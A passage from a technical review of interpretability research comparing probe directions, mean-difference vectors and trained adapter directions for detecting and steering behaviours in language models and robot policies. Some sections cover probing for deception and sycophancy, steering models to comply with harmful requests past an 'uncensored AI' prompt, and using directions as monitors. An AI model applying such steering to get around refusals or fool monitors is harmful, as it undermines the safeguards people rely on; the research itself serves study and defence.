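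In Nabi's tests, both directions separated the two groups almost perfectly, each reaching an AUROC of 1.00 at its best layer. AUROC is the probability that a random example from one group scores higher than a random example from the other, so 0.5 is chance. Both directions were also at or near 1.00 in the middle layers, where they differed most, so more than one direction can separate the groups this well. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached 0.99, which shows that the task needs little understanding and that the directions may mostly reflect vocabulary and topic. The two directions could agree less for behaviours that are harder to recognise.

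Sadeghi and Becker found much lower cosines for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They studied a family of directions that runs from the Fisher probe to the mean difference. Directions at the probe end had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference. These cosines are more than twenty times the chance level, but only 6 to 21 per cent of each vector's squared length lies along the other.

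Part of the gap between these figures and Nabi's could come from regularisation, the penalty that keeps a probe's weights small. Under a very strong penalty, w stays near zero and the probe gives every example a probability of about one half. The weights are then proportional to

mean((y − ½) h),

where y is 1 for examples with the property and 0 for the others. For two groups of equal size, this average is Δμ/4. A heavily regularised logistic probe therefore points along the mean difference, whatever the covariance. With a weaker penalty it can move away, so the cosine between a probe and a mean difference depends partly on a training setting.

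Changing the examples can reduce agreement about as much as changing the method. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* built vectors to make a model's written reasoning mention a misleading hint in the prompt. One contrastive vector came from the model's own reasoning, which another language model labelled as mentioning the hint or not. A second came from templated text that either mentioned the hint or ignored it. Both were mean differences, and their cosine in Gemma-3 12B was 0.80, slightly below Nabi's average for two different methods.

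### Detection and steering at the same side effect

A low cosine between a probe and a mean difference matters more if the two are also good at different tasks. To test this, Sadeghi and Becker used each direction in their family both to detect a concept and to steer towards it. For truthfulness, they labelled 5,882 answers as true or false. The answers came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For sentiment, they used 2,000 positive and negative Yelp reviews. They computed the directions from half of each dataset and tested them on the other half, at one layer a little before the middle of each model.

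Detection was measured by the AUROC of a text's projection onto the direction at the text's last token. Steering was scored differently for each concept. On TruthfulQA, the score was the rise in the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most probable false one. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker gave the model the opening of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured how far steering shifted the odds from eight negative words, such as "terrible", to eight positive ones, such as "great".

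Steering comparisons also need a rule for setting steering strength, because a longer vector usually has a larger effect but also disturbs the model's other behavior. Sadeghi and Becker used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much each vector changed the model's next-token probabilities on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. They then compared steering effects at the strengths where this divergence reached the same small value for every direction.

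Detection worked best near λ = τ, where τ is the average within-class variance per dimension. AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 near that value and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best much closer to the mean difference, at λ between 10τ and 316τ. The best probe and the best steering direction differed in all six combinations of model and concept.

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the test at ten depths in each model and found the same ordering in 59 of 60 combinations. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer at all. The criterion compares a detection range and a steering range, each containing the directions that are statistically hard to distinguish from the best one. It allows the two ranges to overlap, but they did so in only five of the 60 combinations, so the result doesn't depend much on that allowance. The ordering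 also held in the four cases where rotating activations towards a direction, instead of adding a vector, produced a large enough side effect for the comparison.

The cosines explain most of this pattern. Suppose only the part of a push that lies along Δμ changes the behaviour. A direction's effect relative to the mean difference is then

(strength allowed for the direction / strength allowed for Δμ) × cos(direction, Δμ).

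With the side effect held fixed, steering along directions at the probe end of the family could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as steering along the mean difference. If the effect scales with a direction's cosine with the mean difference, a probe with a cosine of 0.25 would need steering four times as strong to have the same effect, which would have exceeded the permitted side effect. Across the whole family, predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 to 1.00.

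The formula also shows how an intermediate direction can steer better than the mean difference. It is slightly less aligned with Δμ, but if it causes fewer side effects, it can be applied more strongly. For sentiment at λ = 100τ, the formula predicts gains of 12 per cent in Llama and 19 per cent in Qwen. The measured gains were 29 and 51 per cent, so part of the direction perpendicular to Δμ must also have helped.

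### How the texts change the result

The gains for sentiment were larger still when Sadeghi and Becker chose the best intermediate direction on one set of held-out reviews and tested it on another. That direction steered 27 to 56 per cent more strongly than the mean difference. This result depended on which texts they used to compute the directions, so it was much less stable than the difference between the best detector and the best steering vector.

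The main experiment used sentiment directions computed from the first 120 words of each review, but the steered prompts contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. A repeat of the experiment used directions computed from the steering prompts themselves, at the token where steering begins. For truthfulness, the repeat removed an instruction that had appeared only in the steering prompt and put the question and answer on separate lines. The table gives each effect as a multiple of the mean difference's effect.

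| Concept and model | λ = τ, original texts | λ = τ, matched texts | Chosen direction, original texts | Chosen direction, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
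| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

For sentiment, matching the texts removed the gain in Llama and Gemma and reduced it in Qwen. Matching also made the direction at λ = τ much weaker relative to the mean difference. The mean difference probably looked worse in the main experiment because it was computed from a different kind of text than the text being steered.

Truthfulness in Gemma showed the opposite pattern. Without the instruction, the mean difference had only a third of its previous effect, so the chosen direction gained an apparent advantage of 87 per cent. Even the direction at λ = τ now beat the mean difference. The robust result is that the best steering directions still lay further towards Δμ than the best probes in all six cases. The mean difference is often a good steering vector, but the experiments don't show that it is generally the best.

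Probes and mean differences differed less in their steering effects for a third concept, whether a model can answer a question. Sadeghi and Becker computed directions that separated answerable from unanswerable questions, then steered towards "unknown" to make the models decline to answer. Among inconsistent wrong answers, steering with the probe increased refusals to guess by 32 percentage points in Llama, compared with 44 for the mean difference. The increases were 28 and 30 points in Qwen, and both were 18 in Gemma. A probe can therefore steer about as well as a mean difference for some concepts.

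All these probes came from a formula, so the results may not carry over fully to the probes researchers usually train.

### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared trained logistic regression probes with mean differences in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested three properties: deception, high-stakes situations, and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. They report that logistic regression detects best and the mean difference steers best for deception and high stakes, while the reverse holds for sycophancy.

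The reversal largely disappears when the directions being compared use the same choice of tokens. Bajwa and Poesio built some directions from the last relevant token and others from an average over all relevant tokens. The table gives AUROCs on test data from sources or domains outside the training set. The deception figures combine two test sets.

| Property | Mean difference, all tokens | Logistic probe, all tokens | Mean difference, last token | Logistic probe, last token |
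|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.679 | 0.722 | 0.696 | 0.571 |
| High stakes | 0.737 | 0.774 | 0.687 | 0.686 |
| Sycophancy | 0.802 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.847 |

The logistic probe scores higher than the mean difference for every property when activations are averaged over all tokens, but the mean difference scores at least as high when only the last token is used. Some of these gaps are small compared with their uncertainty, but the choice of tokens matters as much as the choice of method. In the sycophancy data, the replies follow a template and differ mainly in the final answer, such as the name of a country, so averaging over the whole reply dilutes the difference.

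Bajwa and Poesio steered with the two directions from averaged tokens and a third from an attention probe, a logistic probe that learns how much weight to give each token. They showed the model a transcript without the behaviour, steered the transcript's tokens, and asked the model whether the behaviour was present. A score of 0 means steering didn't change the answer, and 1 means it moved the answer to the average for transcripts with the behaviour.

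On real conversations labelled for high stakes, the mean difference scored 1.34 at the highest strength, the attention probe 0.68 and the ordinary logistic probe 0.32. The order was the same for deception. On sycophancy about arithmetic, the attention probe scored highest, at 0.77, and the mean difference scored 0.40. The attention probe can concentrate on the answer word, so this advantage may also come from the choice of tokens. Bajwa and Poesio didn't steer with the last-token mean difference, the best sycophancy detector, so their experiment can't separate the effect of token choice from that of the method.

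Bajwa and Poesio's scaling may also favour the mean difference, Δμ. They set each vector's length so that a strength of 1 moves the average activation without the behaviour to the average with it. A vector in any other direction can close only the part of that gap that lies along it, so its length would be ‖Δμ‖ times its cosine with Δμ. A probe with a cosine of 0.3 would get a push only three-tenths as long as the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker's rule let probes push harder than the mean difference, but the probes still steered truthfulness less well in the main experiment. The ordering that Bajwa and Poesio report is therefore plausible, but the size of the gaps in their scores is hard to interpret.

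The steering scores also measure how the model judges a transcript, which may differ from how it behaves. When Bajwa and Poesio let the model write its own replies in the deception and high-stakes tests on new data, the behaviour changed little under steering, as judged by a second language model.

### AxBench

The benchmark *AxBench* (2025) tests methods for detecting and steering concepts. Its examples include replies that a language model wrote when told to include a given concept, and plain replies without the concept. Sadeghi and Becker cite its results as evidence that a probe and a mean difference can detect a concept equally well but steer differently.

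This is compatible with the large detection gap that Sadeghi and Becker found, because the two studies score texts differently. *AxBench* projects every token onto the direction and keeps the highest value, whereas Sadeghi and Becker use only the last token. When they scored their own directions the *AxBench* way, the AUROC fell in all six combinations, by as much as 0.10 for truthfulness. They had fitted those directions to last-token activations, so the drop shows that a direction fitted at one position may work poorly at others. It doesn't show that taking the maximum is worse when the directions are fitted to all tokens.

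*AxBench* also includes ReFT-r1, a single direction trained for both detection and steering. If the best direction for detection differs from the best one for steering, a direction trained for both has to compromise. In Sadeghi and Becker's family of directions, for example, moving from the best probe towards the best steering vector always made detection worse.

Sparse-autoencoder features steered worse than simple baselines in *AxBench*. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly dispute this result. They used labelled data to choose and name the features, and came close to the score of the benchmark's LoRA adapter. The original scores may therefore reflect how researchers chose features more than whether the dictionary contained a good steering direction.

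### When cosine and effect come apart

Gemma's mean differences are unusual because they steer the model but are poor at detection, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. This is probably because a large part of each vector lies along directions that neither separate the classes nor change the behaviour. The vector v + v₀ discussed earlier is similar, since v₀ lowers its cosine with other steering vectors without adding to the effect.

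Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the models' activations on neutral text and used them to carry directions from one model to another. The sentiment mean differences carried from Llama and Qwen into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own, but they produced about 70 per cent of its steering effect. Regularised directions from the same family agreed much better, with cosines of up to 0.50 for Llama and 0.64 for Qwen. Gemma's raw mean difference was therefore a poor reference for judging agreement, even though it worked as a steering vector.

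*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* found a similar mismatch within individual models. Its prompts paired multiple-choice questions from MMLU, BBH and GPQA with a hint claiming that a Stanford professor supported a wrong answer. In Gemma-3 12B, the early-layer BBH vector mentioned earlier aligned with none of the others, but it also increased acknowledgment of the hint on MMLU and GPQA. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different datasets were moderately aligned, yet they increased acknowledgment only on GPQA, whichever dataset they came from.

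The effect depended much more on the questions being tested than on the vector. The contrastive vector for Gemma-3 12B raised acknowledgment by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA. Three other vectors raised it by 24 to 28 points on MMLU, even though the target sentence for one of them mentioned no particular hint. That vector and one other were trained by gradient descent to make chosen sentences more probable, and the third came from templated text.

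Transfer between unaligned vectors is weak evidence that many directions control acknowledgment and that each vector found its own, unless random vectors of the same length fail to increase acknowledgment. The study's main experiments added a vector of length 5. Sadeghi and Becker measured activations with a length of about 40,000 at layer 21 of the same Gemma model, so at a layer like that the added vector would be about 1/8,000 as long as the activation. Earlier layers may have shorter activations, and small changes can still matter if they point in a sensitive direction. But the effect of a small push along a useful direction should have roughly tripled when the strength rose from 2.5 to 7.5, and the effects stayed about the same.

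## Rank-one adapters against probe directions on eleven tasks

Hsu and colleagues trained rank-one LoRA adapters for eleven behaviours in four instruction-tuned models and compared their output directions with probe directions for the same behaviours. The average cosine between the two was between 0.01 and 0.05, although both kinds of direction steered the models well on most tasks. By comparison, directions extracted from the same activations can have cosines as low as 0.25 with each other.

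### Two datasets for each behaviour

The probe and the adapters learn each behaviour from different examples. One task, Grandiloquent, steers a model towards ornate vocabulary. Its probe data contain ordinary questions, each followed by an instruction to use either "advanced, complex vocabulary" or "childlike, simple vocabulary", and the probe learns to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Most tasks have 200 probe training prompts, but the jailbreak task has 50.

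The adapters for ornate writing train on ten examples that pair prompts asking for simple vocabulary with ornate replies written by OpenAI's o3-mini. Each adapter must therefore make the model write ornately even though the prompt asks for the opposite. In most of the other tasks, the training prompts also don't ask for the behaviour that the replies show.

Hsu and colleagues trained one LoRA adapter and one ReFT adapter at every layer, training all of a method's layers together. This gave each method one output direction per layer, which they compared with that layer's probe direction. Excluding the jailbreak task, LoRA's average steering accuracy ranged from 62 to 83 per cent across the four models, and ReFT's from 65 to 85 per cent. CLAS, which keeps the probe direction and trains only the strength, ranged from 58 to 88 per cent.

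### The Recursive Feature Machine

The Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) that supplies the probe directions starts with kernel ridge regression, which predicts the label of an activation h from its distance to each training activation hᵢ:

f(h) = α₁K(h, h₁) + … + α_N K(h, h_N), with K(h, hᵢ) = exp(−γ‖h − hᵢ‖_M).

The number γ sets how quickly a training example's influence falls with distance. The weights αᵢ come from fitting the labels with a penalty on overly complex predictors. The distance is ‖v‖_M = √(vᵀMv), where M starts as the identity matrix, so it is ordinary distance at first.

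The RFM then computes the predictor's gradient gᵢ at every training activation and replaces M with the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ. For a unit vector v, vᵀMv is the average of (gᵢᵀv)², which is large if moving along v changes the prediction a lot. In the next round, two activations count as far apart mainly if they differ along directions that strongly affected the previous round's predictions. After up to ten rounds, the probe direction is the leading eigenvector of M, which is the unit vector with the largest vᵀMv. If the predictor were linear, f(h) = wᵀh, every gradient would be w and the method would return the direction of w, as an ordinary linear probe does.

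*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) explains why this eigenvector should correspond to a concept. If a predictor has enough data to learn how strongly a concept is present, the directions that most affect its output should be those along which the concept varies. This argument concerns detection, and Hsu and colleagues chose the RFM's settings also for detection, by how well projections onto the direction correlated with the labels of validation prompts. The procedure does not measure how the direction affects the model's replies, and Sadeghi and Becker's results show that the best direction for detection can steer poorly.

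### Cosines by task

The table gives absolute cosines averaged over layers. The first number in each cell is the cosine between the probe and LoRA, and the second is the cosine between LoRA and ReFT.

| Behaviour (task) | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions without a chat template (Alpaca) | 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.04 |
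| Ornate vocabulary (Grandiloquent) | 0.04 / 0.11 | 0.04 / 0.10 | 0.05 / 0.11 | 0.05 / 0.14 |
| Step-by-step arithmetic (GSM8K) | 0.02 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.10 | 0.01 / 0.11 |
| Rewriting bad film reviews as good ones (IMDb) | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.03 / 0.09 | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.04 / 0.11 |
| Complying with harmful requests (JailbreakBench) | 0.03 / 0.13 | 0.01 / 0.09 | 0.02 / 0.11 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
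| Programming in C++ (LeetCode) | 0.02 / 0.07 | 0.03 / 0.06 | 0.04 / 0.07 | 0.04 / 0.06 |
| Correct answers when told to give wrong ones (MMLU) | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.02 / 0.04 | 0.03 / 0.04 |
| Translating into Chinese and French (MNMT) | 0.01 / 0.10 | 0.01 / 0.09 | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.03 / 0.09 |
| Not repeating when told to repeat (Repetition) | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.02 / 0.04 |
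| Short first-person summaries (TLDR) | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.02 / 0.04 | 0.02 / 0.10 |
| Refusing toxic requests (ToxicChat) | 0.02 / 0.19 | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.02 / 0.13 | 0.02 / 0.08 |
| Chance level | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.018 |

Random directions would have cosines of 0.01 in the three larger models and 0.02 in the smallest, rounded to two decimals. Of the 44 average cosines between the probe and LoRA, 13 are no higher than that, including six of the eleven in Llama-3.1-70B. ReFT is even closer to chance, since its cosine with the probe never exceeds 0.03 and 31 of its 44 averages are at the rounded chance level.

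The ornate vocabulary task has the highest cosines between the probe and LoRA directions, at about three to four times chance. But even a cosine of 0.05 means that only 0.25% of one vector's squared length lies along the other. The standard deviation across layers is almost as large as the average for this task, so the cosine is probably closer to 0.1 in some layers.

The LoRA and ReFT directions are closer to each other than to the probe direction, with a maximum cosine of 0.19 for refusal in Qwen. Independent noise in the adapters' directions can't fully explain their low cosines with the probe. If each adapter had found the probe direction plus independent noise, the cosine between LoRA and ReFT would be roughly the product of their cosines with the probe. For ornate vocabulary in Llama-3.2-1B, that product is 0.05 × 0.03, or 0.0015, but the measured cosine is 0.14, so LoRA and ReFT must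 share something that the probe direction lacks.

Hsu and colleagues attribute this to the adapters' shared training objective. They compared adapters at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, and found that LoRA and ReFT directions became more similar if training continued to the end.

Their comparison doesn't include cosines between adapters trained with different seeds. *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.424 between whole LoRA weight changes trained on the same model and task with different seeds. For rank-one adapters, the cosine between two weight changes is the product of the cosines between their output vectors and between their reading vectors, so if that product were 0.424, the output vectors' cosine would be at least 0.424 in magnitude. This is only a rough reference because the models and training setup were different, but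 it suggests that training noise alone wouldn't bring the cosine down to 0.05.

### Using the directions as monitors

Hsu and colleagues also tested whether the directions could detect the concepts they were meant to control. They projected the activation at each prompt's last token onto the direction, using the output direction for adapters, which gave one number per prompt and layer. They then fitted a ridge regression on up to 100 prompts to predict the label from that number, and measured its accuracy on up to 100 other prompts.

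The table shows accuracy in per cent over all eleven tasks, first averaged over the layers and then at the best layer.

| Direction used as monitor | Qwen, 7B | Llama, 70B | Llama, 8B | Llama, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 96 / 99 | 97 / 99 | 95 / 99 | 93 / 98 |
| LoRA | 71 / 95 | 74 / 97 | 72 / 93 | 70 / 90 |
| ReFT | 69 / 95 | 74 / 96 | 69 / 93 | 68 / 89 |
| Random (Gaussian) | 66 / 92 | 68 / 95 | 67 / 90 | 66 / 87 |
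| First coordinate only | 67 / 90 | 68 / 92 | 69 / 92 | 64 / 87 |

Averaged over layers, LoRA directions are only four to six percentage points better than random ones, and ReFT directions are only two to five points better. In Llama-3.1-8B, reading the first coordinate of the residual stream works slightly better than ReFT.

It may seem odd that a random direction detects anything. But for most tasks the two groups of prompts contain different instructions, so their average activations are far apart. A random direction captures only a small part of the gap between the averages, Δμ, but it also captures only a small part of the variation within each group. Let S² be the total within-group variance, summed over all dimensions. If a few axes don't dominate this variance, the two groups differ along a random direction by about |z|·‖Δμ‖/S standard deviations, where z is a standard normal number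 that depends on the direction. The number of dimensions cancels out. For Gaussian groups of equal size and spread, the average accuracy is then

½ + arctan(‖Δμ‖ / 2S) / π.

This gives 65 per cent if ‖Δμ‖ equals S and 67 per cent if it is 1.2 times S, so a moderate gap is enough to explain the scores of random directions.

The same model explains why the methods look more alike at the best layer. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so a random direction has 28 chances of an unusually large |z|. With ‖Δμ‖ = 1.2S, the best of 28 would typically reach about 91 per cent, and the best of the 80 layers in Llama-3.1-70B about 94 per cent. The measured values are 92 and 95. Picking the best layer can add little to the probe's score because its average is already above 90 per cent. A high best-layer score is therefore weak evidence about an adapter's direction. In Llama-3.1-70B, the LoRA direction for the jailbreak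 task reached 100 per cent at its best layer, although the adapter almost never made the model comply with a harmful request. That test used only 25 prompts.

Refusal is a harder test because the toxic and benign prompts are ordinary user messages, with no added instructions to tell them apart. Averaged over layers, LoRA directions classified these prompts with 55 to 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 80 to 86 per cent for the probe. In Llama-3.1-8B, the LoRA adapter got a perfect score on the refusal steering test, but its output direction detected toxic prompts only 56 per cent of the time.

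The monitoring test favours the probe, which was trained on the same kinds of labelled prompts at the same token position. It also uses the adapter's output vector b, although the reading vector a determines when the adapter acts. A refusal adapter could detect toxic requests with a and write a direction b that is unrelated to toxicity until the reply begins. Hsu and colleagues' result shows that the output directions are poor monitors of these prompts, but the adapters could still contain good monitors. In ReFT, the reading vector w has the same dimension as the residual stream, so the same test would work for it.

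### Steering along random directions

A trained direction can steer a model without representing the behaviour. Hsu and colleagues replaced the probe direction at each layer with a random one and steered with it, using either a fixed strength or the context-dependent strength of CLAS.

| Direction and strength | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, fixed | 32% | 36% | 25% | 23% |
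| Random, context-dependent | 72% | 66% | 63% | 47% |
| Probe, fixed | 65% | 74% | 74% | 51% |
| Probe, context-dependent | 87% | 88% | 84% | 59% |

At a fixed strength, random directions had almost no effect in Qwen, where the unsteered model also averaged 32 per cent. When the strength varied with context, accuracy with random directions more than doubled and exceeded accuracy with the probe direction at a fixed strength. Even steering along a single coordinate of the residual stream reached 64 per cent.

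A random direction probably has only a small overlap with whatever the later layers respond to, so it needs a strong push to change the reply. Applying such a push equally at every token would also disrupt the rest of the text. CLAS can vary the push's size and sign from token to token, and can use a different pattern at each layer. An experiment with probe directions suggests that the dependence on context is what matters. When Hsu and colleagues used gradient descent to learn a separate fixed strength for each layer, accuracy in Qwen was only 54 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for CLAS.

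Random directions matched the probe on six of the eleven tasks, including refusal, arithmetic and C++. For C++, both improved accuracy by 62 percentage points on average. But for ornate vocabulary, random directions gained only 7 points while the probe gained 70. Random directions also failed at short summaries and at following instructions without a chat template, and partly succeeded at jailbreaking and rewriting reviews.

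A rank-one adapter, like CLAS, pushes in a fixed direction and varies only the strength with the input. If training can produce refusal by adjusting the strength along a random direction, then successful steering is no evidence that the adapter's direction b represents refusal. Across all eleven tasks, random directions with context-dependent strength scored 72 per cent in Qwen, the same as LoRA with its trained directions. But LoRA's failure on the jailbreak task lowered its average, and LoRA did better than random directions in the three Llama models.

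If this explanation is right, adapters and probes should agree more on tasks where the direction matters, but the evidence is mixed. The probe's advantage over random directions is largest for ornate vocabulary, which also has the highest cosines between the probe and LoRA. Rewriting reviews is fairly high on both measures too. But the cosines for C++ are about as high as those for rewriting reviews, even though random directions produce C++ just as well as the probe does.

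### Other explanations for the low cosines

The low cosines could come from differences in prompts and token positions between the probe and the adapters, rather than from the difference between training and extraction. In the refusal task, for example, the adapters' training prompts began with an instruction to act as an uncensored AI without rules. The probe's prompts had no such instruction, so only the adapter had to counter it as well as recognise toxic requests. For ornate vocabulary, a probe trained on activations from ornate and plain replies, rather than from instructions to write them, might be closer to the adapter.

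Training the adapters in every layer together could also reduce their agreement with the probes. Each layer's probe is fitted separately and has to separate the groups by itself, whereas an adapter needs to contribute only part of the change and can build on or compensate for adapters in other layers. Its direction may therefore differ from the one training would find if only that layer had an adapter.

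Hsu and colleagues also trained the adapters very briefly, using ten examples in batches of ten for at most eight passes, so each run had at most eight updates. With AdamW and a learning rate of 0.003, a coordinate could move by about 0.024 in total. If ReFT's output vector starts as a random unit vector in Llama-3.1-8B, its coordinates have a typical size of 0.016, and roughly 30 per cent or more of the final squared length would still come from the random start. This could explain why ReFT is closer to chance than LoRA, whose output vector normally starts at zero. With 100 examples, LoRA's average accuracy in Qwen rose from 72 to 88 per cent. The reported cosines come from the adapters trained on ten examples, so they don't show whether more data would move the directions closer to the probe.

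On the jailbreak task, the adapters didn't learn the intended behaviour. LoRA scored 1 or 2 per cent in every model, and ReFT scored zero. The training replies contained only the opening of a compliant answer, and in a sample from Llama-3.1-70B both adapters made the model repeat such an opening over and over. The cosine between LoRA and ReFT on this task was still 0.09 to 0.13, among the highest in the study. Agreement between two adapters can therefore reflect a phrase that both learned to produce, rather than the intended behaviour.

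CLAS was trained on the same incomplete replies and scored 65 to 88 per cent on the jailbreak task, so fixing the direction in advance helped. The quality of the probe direction explains only part of this, because CLAS with random directions also raised the jailbreak score by an average of 27 percentage points. A model that can adjust only the strength of a fixed direction may be less able to memorise an opening phrase.

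Hsu and colleagues also steered with mean differences. With these, CLAS came within one percentage point of its accuracy with RFM directions in Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.2-1B, but fell about four points short in Qwen2.5-7B and six in Llama-3.1-8B. Their published cosines compare the adapters only with RFM directions, so they don't establish how closely the adapters align with mean differences. Even if an RFM direction had a cosine of 0.9 with the mean difference and only 0.02 with an adapter, the mean difference could still have a cosine of up to 0.45 with that adapter.

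The monitoring results suggest the actual value is much lower. Under the simple Gaussian model, a direction's accuracy depends on how much of the mean difference Δμ lies along it. LoRA's accuracy of 70 to 74 per cent corresponds to an overlap about 1.3 to 1.5 times that of a random direction, or a cosine of 0.01 to 0.02 with Δμ. This estimate would be too low if the adapters wrote along axes where activations vary unusually widely, because the variation would hide the gap between the groups, and only a direct measurement could rule that out.

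### Trained directions in robot policies

*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that trained directions could predict robots' success. It studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The main model, π0.5, starts from random noise and refines it into a movement over a few steps. At each step, a small part of the network produces a shift vector, which the model adds to its normalised hidden state before every attention and MLP sublayer. The shift depends only on the step number, not on the images or the instruction, so it is a trained constant vector for each step and sublayer.

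Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at practice tasks, changes these shifts. The trained direction is the change, Δb = b_RL − b_base. The part of the network that produces the shifts accounts for much of what the robot learns. On the ManiSkill benchmark, the fully trained policy succeeded 89.1 per cent of the time. When Oh and colleagues kept the training changes in that part but undid those in attention and the MLPs, the success rate fell only to 87.5 per cent.

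To use the directions as monitors, Oh and colleagues projected the hidden states onto Δb at each sublayer and refinement step, averaged each projection over an attempt at a task, and trained a logistic regression on all the averages. They tested it on tasks that weren't in its training data. For the policy before reinforcement learning, it predicted success with a rounded AUROC of at least 0.99 on four of five benchmarks and 0.74 on the fifth. For the trained policy, the scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.98. A single direction reached 0.97 to 0.99 on three benchmarks before reinforcement learning but was no better than chance on the other two.

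These scores are much higher than those of LoRA and ReFT, and the difference could plausibly be real for two reasons. The robot policies were trained at length rather than with eight updates from ten examples. Their shift vectors also can't vary with the input, so training has to find a direction that works at a constant strength. Hsu and colleagues found that random directions were nearly useless for steering under that restriction.

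But the control in the prediction test can't show that these directions are special. Oh and colleagues compared their classifier with classifiers trained on shuffled success labels, which performed at chance. This comparison shows that the hidden states contain information about success, but many random directions could reveal the same information, especially when a classifier combines them. On the LIBERO benchmarks, the classifier uses 180 projections, because π0.5 has 18 layers with two sublayers each and runs five refinement steps.

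The signs of the projections also cast doubt on whether Δb points towards the activations of successful attempts. If it did, the projection should usually be higher when the robot succeeds, but this was true for only 53 per cent of the directions before reinforcement learning and 48 per cent afterwards. Oh and colleagues suggest that training raises activation along some directions and lowers it along others, but random directions would produce the same nearly even split.

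Their steering experiment has a better control, random directions of the same length. They moved the trained policy's hidden states along a single Δb whenever the projection differed from its average in successful attempts. Success rose by 2 to 4 percentage points on all five benchmarks, whereas the random directions changed it by between −2.6 and +0.5 points. At the best strength for each benchmark, adding the shift changes to the original policy recovered 46 to 90 per cent of the improvement from reinforcement learning. The trained directions therefore control the robot better than random ones do, but the prediction test would need to be repeated with random directions to show that the trained ones also detect success better.

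## Trained constant vectors against contrastive vectors

Hsu and colleagues compared probes with adapters that worked together across every layer and could change their strength from token to token. A constant vector in a single layer can do neither, so its direction matters more, and it is a closer counterpart to a contrastive vector. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained such vectors and compared some of them with the contrastive vector an experimenter would naturally try first. Both kinds could steer the model, but the cosine similarities between them were very low, and repeated training runs also gave different vectors.

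### Facts that the training data only imply

In out-of-context reasoning, a model applies a fact that its fine-tuning data implied but never stated. Wang and colleagues studied it on three main tasks in Gemma 3 12B, whose residual stream has 3,840 dimensions.

The Risky/Safe task trains the model to choose consistently between a gamble and a safe option. *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness*, an earlier account of the same experiments, describes a dataset of 288 multiple-choice questions. In one, the model chooses between a meme that will certainly get 100 likes and a meme that will get either 1,000 likes or none. Neither option is labeled as risky. The model is then tested on questions about its own attitude to risk, which isn't mentioned in the training data.

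In the Functions task, a Python function such as f(x) = 3x + 2 has a random six-letter name, and the model learns to predict its outputs. At test time, the model must describe the function in words or code. In the Locations task, a real city has a codename such as "City 12345", and the model is trained on the city's distance and compass direction from other cities. At test time, it must name the city and answer factual questions about it.

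### One direction from a rank-64 adapter

Wang and colleagues first trained rank-64 LoRA adapters, which can write in up to 64 independent directions. An adapter on the MLP's output matrix in one layer was often enough. On Risky/Safe, a single adapter in the best layer, 22, did as well as adapters in every layer. On Functions and Locations, adapters in every layer almost completely failed the test, while one adapter in a well-chosen layer succeeded at least partly. The best layer was 2 for 3x + 2 and 15 for Tokyo. Wang and colleagues suggest that a single adapter is less prone to overfitting.

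To see how many directions the adapter used, they recorded the vector it added at each of the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. Nearly all of the 780 pairs of these 40 vectors had an absolute cosine close to 1, so the adapter's vectors lay along almost exactly one line, even on text unrelated to the task.

Such high cosines don't show that the adapter's output always has the same strength, or even the same sign, along the shared direction. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether a constant vector could replace the adapter. For the vector's direction, they used either the first principal component of the 20 vectors from one passage or the average of those vectors after scaling each to length 1. They set its length to the average projection of the adapter's output onto that direction. On the Functions task, these vectors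 also produced out-of-context reasoning in early layers, but less reliably and less strongly than the adapter. Variation in the adapter's strength could explain part of this gap, for example if its output was larger at the function's name than at other tokens.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, got similar results with rank-one adapters in other models. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to write insecure code and then asked it about the code it writes. The model described its behaviour correctly in 85 per cent of answers with the adapter, 76 per cent with the principal component and 87 per cent with a constant vector trained from scratch.

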